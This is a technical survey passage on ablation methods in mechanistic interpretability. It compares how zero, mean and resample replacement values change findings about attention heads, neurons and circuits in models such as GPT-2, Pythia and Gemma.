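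The network also differed from a transformer in using batch normalization, which in a finished model usually rescales each map by fixed numbers stored during training. Zeroing one map then does not change how the others are scaled. In a transformer, LayerNorm and RMSNorm recompute the scale from the altered stream. Finally, the experiment removed many maps at once. When many maps are replaced with their means, small errors can add up in the next layer, while many zeros may resemble the activations for an image with few features. Morcos and colleagues did not test which of these differences mattered.

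In GPT-2 small, the order was the reverse, with mean ablation doing less damage on average than zero ablation in Li and Janson's comparison.

### Attention neurons in four transformers

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, made a similar comparison in transformers and added a fourth candidate, the most common value. To find it, they sorted each neuron's activations into narrow bins and took the middle of the fullest bin. Their "attention neurons" are the entries of a head's weighted average before it is multiplied by the matrix $W_O$. They replaced the values of a random 50% or 90% of these neurons in two ordinary language models (OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B), a language model that fills in missing words (RoBERTa Large) and an image classifier (ViT). The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over three random selections.

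| | OPT | Mistral | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Half: most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Half: mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Half: zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| 90%: most common value | 12.8 | 11.7 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| 90%: mean | 12.6 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 0.2 |
| 90%: zero | 11.1 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 0.5 |

The most common value did best in both ordinary language models, followed by the mean and then zero. In RoBERTa, the most common value did best with half the neurons replaced but worst with 90% replaced, where zero did best. The differences in ViT were too small to matter. Several of the other differences were no larger than the variation between random selections. With half of OPT's neurons set to zero, for example, the standard deviation across selections was 2.8 percentage points.

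The three constants probably performed alike because they were often nearly the same number. Pochinkov and colleagues found that the activations of most attention neurons are distributed roughly symmetrically around zero. If a neuron's mean is a tenth of its standard deviation, removing that mean accounts for about 1% of the squared change from zero ablation. A minority of neurons had other distributions, including some with two common values, neither of them zero. Averaging over a random half of all neurons hides the effect of ablating these.

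Resampling did far worse in most cases. With half the neurons replaced, the best version gave 29.9% in OPT and 27.0% in Mistral. But Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens, text that OPT had generated, or random pixels. Resample ablation normally takes them from ordinary inputs, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it works. Even so, with 90% of the neurons replaced in RoBERTa, random tokens gave the lowest loss of any method (11.3, compared with 13.0 for zero), so no method was the least damaging in every case.

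### Zeroed weights are a different matter

Some studies zero a model's weights instead of its activations. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) did this in five models with about one billion parameters each, to compare the resulting errors with those of people whose language is impaired by brain damage. In each run, they zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the entries in one weight matrix in one layer.

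A partial lesion of this kind changes how the model computes many activations at once, without setting any particular activation to zero. If half of a head's key weights are zero, its attention scores are on average half as large, so attention becomes more even. For example, halving scores of 2 and 0 to 1 and 0 changes the attention weights from 88% and 12% to 73% and 27%. Roll and colleagues did not scale up the surviving weights as dropout would, because they wanted to damage the model rather than preserve its average behaviour.

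A complete lesion, by contrast, often has the same effect as ablating activations. Zeroing all the query weights or all the key weights makes attention uniform, just as zeroing the queries does. Zeroing the value or output weights makes the attention layer output zero. In a gated MLP without biases, zeroing any one of the three matrices makes the MLP output zero, since the product is zero if either factor is. Complete lesions of these seven matrices therefore have only three distinct effects on a layer. Any differences that Roll and colleagues found between lesions of the three MLP matrices must come from the partial lesions.

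To check whether zero was a peculiar choice, they repeated some lesions in Gemma 3 1B with mean weights:

| Replacement | Size relative to the removed weights | Typical difference in KL divergence from zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the whole matrix | 0.2% | About 2% |
| Mean of each row | 2.5% | About 17% |
| Mean of each column | 4.9% | About 55% |

Replacing weights with the mean of the whole matrix was nearly the same as zeroing them, because positive and negative weights almost cancel. The generated texts still differed noticeably. This can happen when a model always picks its most probable token, because one changed word can alter everything after it.

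This is a good defence of zero as a replacement for weights, but it does not extend to activations. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 1 and −1, and the two activations it receives average 10 and 4. Its weights have a mean of zero, but its input averages 6. Setting the weights to zero, which is also their mean, makes the input 0 and removes the constant 6 that mean ablation would keep.

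## How findings about circuits change with the replacement value

Changing the replacement value has changed conclusions about what a single head does and whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour. Conclusions about whether a circuit is necessary have changed less.

### One head and one latent

In an informal experiment from May 2026, a hobbyist trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B after layer 12. One latent activated when a word or phrase appeared a second time. To find which attention head made this latent activate, the hobbyist ablated that layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 sequences of the form "A B … A", where the natural continuation is B.

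| Head ablated | Change in the latent, with zero | Change in the latent, with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | About 0 | +14% |

Zero-ablating head 3 makes it look like the main source of the latent, but mean-ablating it slightly raises the latent's activation. The hobbyist had already drafted a write-up describing the zero-ablation result as a circuit of one head and one latent. This informal result comes from a single layer of one model, and the hobbyist warns against relying on the effect sizes, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often.

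The mean ablation result does not rule out a role for head 3 either. The hobbyist averaged each head's output over the same sequences, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3 writes a signal whenever something repeats, that signal is part of its mean output, and mean ablation leaves it in place. Zero ablation removes the signal, but it also removes any constant unrelated to repetition. Averaging over sequences without a repetition would help separate the two explanations, because that average would contain the unrelated constant but not the signal.

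### Keeping a circuit and replacing everything else

A sufficiency test replaces nearly the whole model, so the replacement value has far more influence. *Through the Looking Glass* compares the two kinds of test in a 12-layer model that Oskin trained with GPT-2 small's architecture. Oskin counts every MLP neuron and every entry of every head's weighted average as a separate component, which makes 46,080 components. For a typical prediction, 53 of them account for 90% of the net direct effect on the predicted token's logit.

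Oskin replaced the components that this method identified, then did the reverse, keeping them and replacing everything else:

| Replacement | Circuit replaced: prediction changes | Everything else replaced: prediction survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resample | 75% | 3% |

All three methods lead to the same conclusion about whether the circuit is necessary for the prediction. But a researcher who used zeros would report that the circuit is often sufficient to produce it, while one who resampled would report that it almost never is.

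Oskin attributes the high figure for zero to components that lower the predicted token's logit. In this model, their negative contributions are typically twenty times as large as the net contribution. If the net is 10, for example, some components add 210 and others subtract 200. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes most of the negative contributions, so the logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

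The 3% under resampling is not a neutral measurement either. The replaced components carry outputs from another text, which together tend to favour that text's next token. The circuit then has to override a competing prediction, which is harder than producing its own without interference.

In a separate experiment, Oskin searched for the smallest set of components that would still produce the predicted token with everything else at that position set to zero. The median was eight. Eight randomly chosen components never produced the token in any of the 115 predictions tested. (Oskin had first excluded the 12% of predictions that the model got right with no components kept at all.)

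To answer the objection that so many zeros take the model off-distribution, Oskin ran another version of the search with two backgrounds, zero and a linear estimate of what each layer would normally add given the stream it received. The median set had 16 components with zeros and 18 with the estimate. This is good evidence that small sufficient sets exist with either background, but it does not show that the same set works with both, because the search could choose different components each time. Sufficient sets are far from unique in this model. When Oskin started the search from two different places, the resulting sets shared an average of 31% of their combined members, and a fifth of the pairs shared none.

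### How zero can flatter or ruin a circuit

Zeroing everything outside a circuit removes opposition to the answer, which helps the circuit. It also removes constants that the circuit's own components need as input, which hurts it. Suppose a circuit adds 6 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one, and the other components always subtract 4. The intact model's lead is 2. The result of zeroing the others depends on how much of the circuit's output relies on a constant from outside:

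| Without the outside constant, the circuit adds | Lead, others at their means | Lead, others at zero | Score with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 300% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The score is the ablated model's lead as a percentage of the intact model's lead, the measure Wang and colleagues used for their name circuit. In the middle row, the circuit has lost two thirds of its output but still scores 100%, because the loss of the opposition happens to offset the loss of the constant.

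*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines copying in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and reports a case where zero ablation does severe damage. The models were given sequences of unrelated words: five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the original five again. They then had to produce the target.

The study used ACDC to find circuits. This algorithm goes through the connections between components and removes each one whose replacement barely changes the output. The replacement values came from a copy of the prompt without the repetition. This is counterfactual ablation, which the study calls resample ablation. In the four larger models, the circuits kept between 3% and 12% of all connections and answered correctly 88% to 96% of the time.

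Mean ablation reduced the circuits' accuracy to between 14% and 68%, depending on the model. Zero ablation reduced it to below 0.4% in the three largest models. Makou and colleagues attribute the drop under zero ablation to activations moving too far from those the model normally produces.

The search method probably contributed as well. The edited prompt differs from the original only in the last five of its 21 positions. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the activations at the first 16 positions are identical in both versions, and replacing them changes nothing. The algorithm can therefore remove a connection that carries a constant the model needs. Zero ablation then removes that constant at all 21 positions. A search that used zeros would have had to keep such connections, and would probably have found larger circuits.

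The collapse also depends on how strictly the test isolates a circuit. When the researchers kept all outgoing connections of every component with at least one connection in the circuit, the three largest models retained 35% to 90% accuracy under zero ablation.

Mean ablation can also make a circuit fail. In the same three models, the connections shared by all the copying circuits scored between 12% and 51% under counterfactual ablation, but at most 0.5% under mean ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, reports a similar problem on a task about Python docstrings, the comments that describe a function. It normally replaces ablated connections with activations from an edited prompt. With means instead, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. The paper observes that results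 seem to become more sensitive to the replacement as more connections are ablated, and states that its circuits are not meant to work with all other activity set to zero.

### A small effect that appears to vanish

In the copying study, Makou and colleagues mainly tested whether models use different mechanisms for rare and common words. They found a circuit for each of four bands of word frequency and one for a mixed control set. They then started from the core shared by all five circuits, added the connections that one band's circuit had beyond that core, and measured the gain in accuracy. If models had a separate mechanism for rare words, adding its connections should improve accuracy mostly on rare words.

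The added connections helped with all bands, but slightly more with their own. This table gives the extra gain on a circuit's own band, in percentage points:

| Model | Counterfactual | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every model under counterfactual ablation and nearly disappeared under zero ablation. Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage came from the replacement values and was not a sign of real specialization.

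The zero-ablation results only weakly support this. In the three largest models, adding the connections under zero ablation raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points on any band, which is too little to reveal a difference between bands. The best evidence comes from Pythia-160M, where the connections raised accuracy by 12.7 points both on their own band and on the others.

None of the differences under mean ablation was statistically significant, but the estimates in the three largest models were two to four times as large as under counterfactual ablation, so the results do not show that the advantage disappears. The study's broader conclusion is better supported, because most of the gain carried over to the other bands under both mean and counterfactual ablation.

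The researchers are more careful about their second task, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are". Pythia-410M again had a significant advantage under counterfactual ablation and none under zero ablation, but a direct comparison of the two methods found no reliable difference between them. The researchers note that an effect can be significant under one method and not the other without the two results being inconsistent. Under zero ablation, the circuits on this task scored between 33% and 51%, no better than guessing between two verbs, so these results also provide little evidence about specialization.

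### Where zeros and means agree

The best evidence of agreement comes from the necessity tests by Li and Subramani, who found circuits for six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions, in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to four billion parameters. They then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on its own task and on the other five.

For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the researchers found the circuits. The main conclusions were also the same under both methods. Ablating a circuit of heads and MLP blocks reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the circuit's own task, while ablating a neuron circuit mostly reduced accuracy on its own task.

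This agreement may arise partly because the ablations removed so much of the model. In the two Gemma models, one circuit-finding method typically selected 24 components per example, and 20 to 24 of them were MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks. A model that has lost most of them is likely to answer badly whether they are replaced with zeros or means, which leaves little room for accuracy to differ. The correlation of 0.97 here doesn't show that zero and mean ablation would give similar results for a single head, and Li and Janson's measurements on GPT-2 small suggest that they often would not.

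The neuron circuits show some differences. Here is how much more, in percentage points, a circuit's ablation damaged its own task than the others:

| How the researchers found the neurons | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 26.8 | 30.7 |

If zeroing one task's neurons also removes constants that the other tasks use, we would expect a larger gap under mean ablation than under zero ablation. Li and Subramani took their means from prompts for the task they were testing, so mean ablation kept those constants in place. The choice between zeros and means mattered more in some individual cases. For the RelP neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the estimated necessity of the circuits was 0.49 with zeros and 0.36 with means. Necessity here is how much more ablating the circuit reduces accuracy than a random ablation does,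 as a fraction of the model's original accuracy.

Agreement was closer for smaller neuron circuits. When the researchers kept only neurons that appeared in at least 75% of a task's examples instead of 50%, the circuits shrank by a factor of five to ten, and the correlations rose to 0.98 and 0.97. This fits *Circuit Condensation*, where the replacement value affected the result more when more of the model was replaced.

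Even within one study, whether zero and mean ablation agree can depend on the task. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) studied circuits for string-editing operations. The two methods gave closely matching results for operations that take two strings, but not for operations that take one. For those, some patterns visible with mean ablation did not appear with zero ablation.

### What the score of a circuit measures

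Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit's score depends on how the circuit is tested as well as on the circuit itself. They examined published circuits for the name task, Python docstrings and facts about athletes, and found that small changes in method could change the scores considerably. For example, the name circuit specifies connections between heads, but Wang and colleagues had tested it by ablating whole heads.

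Two seemingly equivalent tests of a circuit can give different results. In the first, a researcher runs the original prompt and replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from an edited prompt. If the researcher replaces individual connections, the information that distinguishes the prompts can reach the output only through the circuit. In the second, the researcher runs the edited prompt and inserts the circuit's activations from the original. These activations also reach components outside the circuit, which can use them to help produce the answer, so a circuit that passes the second test may fail the first.

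The replacement value also determines which task the circuit has to perform. Mean and resample ablation keep whatever the reference prompts have in common. Miller and colleagues consider this an advantage because it lets researchers study a narrow task without explaining general processing such as grammar.

### Constant information about the task

Mean ablation can miss a component that a researcher might want to find if the component's output is the same on every prompt in the study. Suppose one component writes 8 when the text is Python code and 0 otherwise, and later layers need this signal to complete a docstring. In a study of docstrings, every prompt is Python code, so the component's mean is 8. Mean ablation and resampling from the same prompts both replace 8 with 8, so neither has any effect. Zero ablation removes the signal, which shows that the model needs it.

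A broader reference distribution can reveal it too. Suppose that 5% of a general collection of text is Python code, and that a second component carries the same signal on top of a constant of 20. These are the values that each method would write on a docstring prompt:

| Replacement | Component that writes 8 or 0 | Component that writes 28 or 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over docstring prompts | 8 | 28 |
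| Mean over general text | 0.4 | 20.4 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |

For the first component, zero and the general mean are almost the same, and replacing the activation with either removes the information that the text is code. For the second, only the general mean removes the signal while leaving the constant nearly intact. Zero removes both, so we could not tell from the damage whether the model had lost the information about Python or just an implicit bias term.

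### The case for zero

Zero ablation is a better choice for finding what a model needs to produce a behaviour from scratch. In a sufficiency test with mean ablation, the components outside the circuit still supply everything the reference prompts have in common. A docstring circuit could pass without any component that recognises Python, because the averaged outputs of the rest of the model already carry that information. With zero ablation, the circuit has to include the components that recognise Python.

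Zero-ablating everything outside the circuit makes "sufficient" a stronger claim, and the relevant one for an engineer who wants to delete the rest of the model. But the circuit must then also include components whose only role is to supply constants, so it may be larger and harder to interpret than one that explains only how the model chooses its answer.

In Oskin's search, "from scratch" meant that the eight components worked with the current token's embedding intact and all earlier positions running normally. Any attention components among the eight could therefore read fully processed information from the preceding text. Oskin claims only that eight components need to be active at the current position, not that eight are enough to run the transformer.

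The same reasoning could justify the use of zero ablation in *Thinking Sparks!*, whose pilot found little difference between groups of heads under mean ablation. Suppose a reasoning head writes a signal that stays steady throughout a solution and keeps the model working step by step. Replacing the head's output with its average over solutions would preserve this signal, while replacing it with zero would remove it. Zero ablation alone cannot distinguish such a signal from an offset unrelated to reasoning, but the paper's limited claim, necessity under complete removal, is compatible with both.

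### The mean depends on its reference prompts

Defenders of zero can also reply that the mean involves its own arbitrary choice of which texts to average over, whereas zero is the same value for every researcher who ablates the same weights in the same place.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) shows how much the replacement value could matter. The study examined how three models, each with three to four billion parameters, learn from examples in a prompt. Each prompt listed sentences with invented labels, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for pleasant events, and the model had to label a new sentence. Gao and Gao used mean ablation, with averages taken over the set of prompts.

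In their account, some heads look up the right label among the examples, but only when a signal from earlier layers indicates that at least one label has already occurred twice. Two of their prompt sets contain three or six examples of each label, so a label has always repeated by the time the model reaches the new sentence. The signal is therefore constant across these sets, and averaging over them would preserve it. The signal varies in another set, which pairs prompts where every label appears twice with prompts where every label appears once.

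Call the signal 1 when a label has repeated and 0 when none has. Replacing it with its mean would then have these effects on the lookup:

| Reference prompts | Mean signal | On a prompt with repeated labels | On a prompt without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All repeat their labels | 1 | No change | Switches the lookup on |
| Half repeat their labels | 0.5 | Weakens the lookup | Partly switches it on |
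| None repeat their labels | 0 | Switches the lookup off | No change |

A researcher who tested the components behind this signal on prompts with repeated labels could therefore conclude either that the components do nothing or that the lookup needs them, depending on the reference prompts. Gao and Gao also tested the signal without an average, by adding its direction to the residual stream and measuring where the lookup heads attended.

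The replacement value can even reverse the sign of an effect. Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads that lower the logit of whichever label appeared most recently. Suppose one such head lowers it by 1, the right answer is always "bar", and the last example is labelled "foo" in half of the test prompts and "bar" in the other half. The head raises the logit of "bar" relative to "foo" by 1 when the last label is "foo" and lowers it by 1 when the last label is "bar", so its average effect is zero.

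A mean over prompts that end with "foo" always favours "bar" as the replacement. Ablation then raises the average lead by 1, so the head appears to harm performance. With a mean over prompts that end with "bar", ablation lowers the average lead by 1, so the same head appears to help. A balanced reference set gives an average change of zero, as does zero ablation in this example, because the head's outputs for the two labels are exact opposites.
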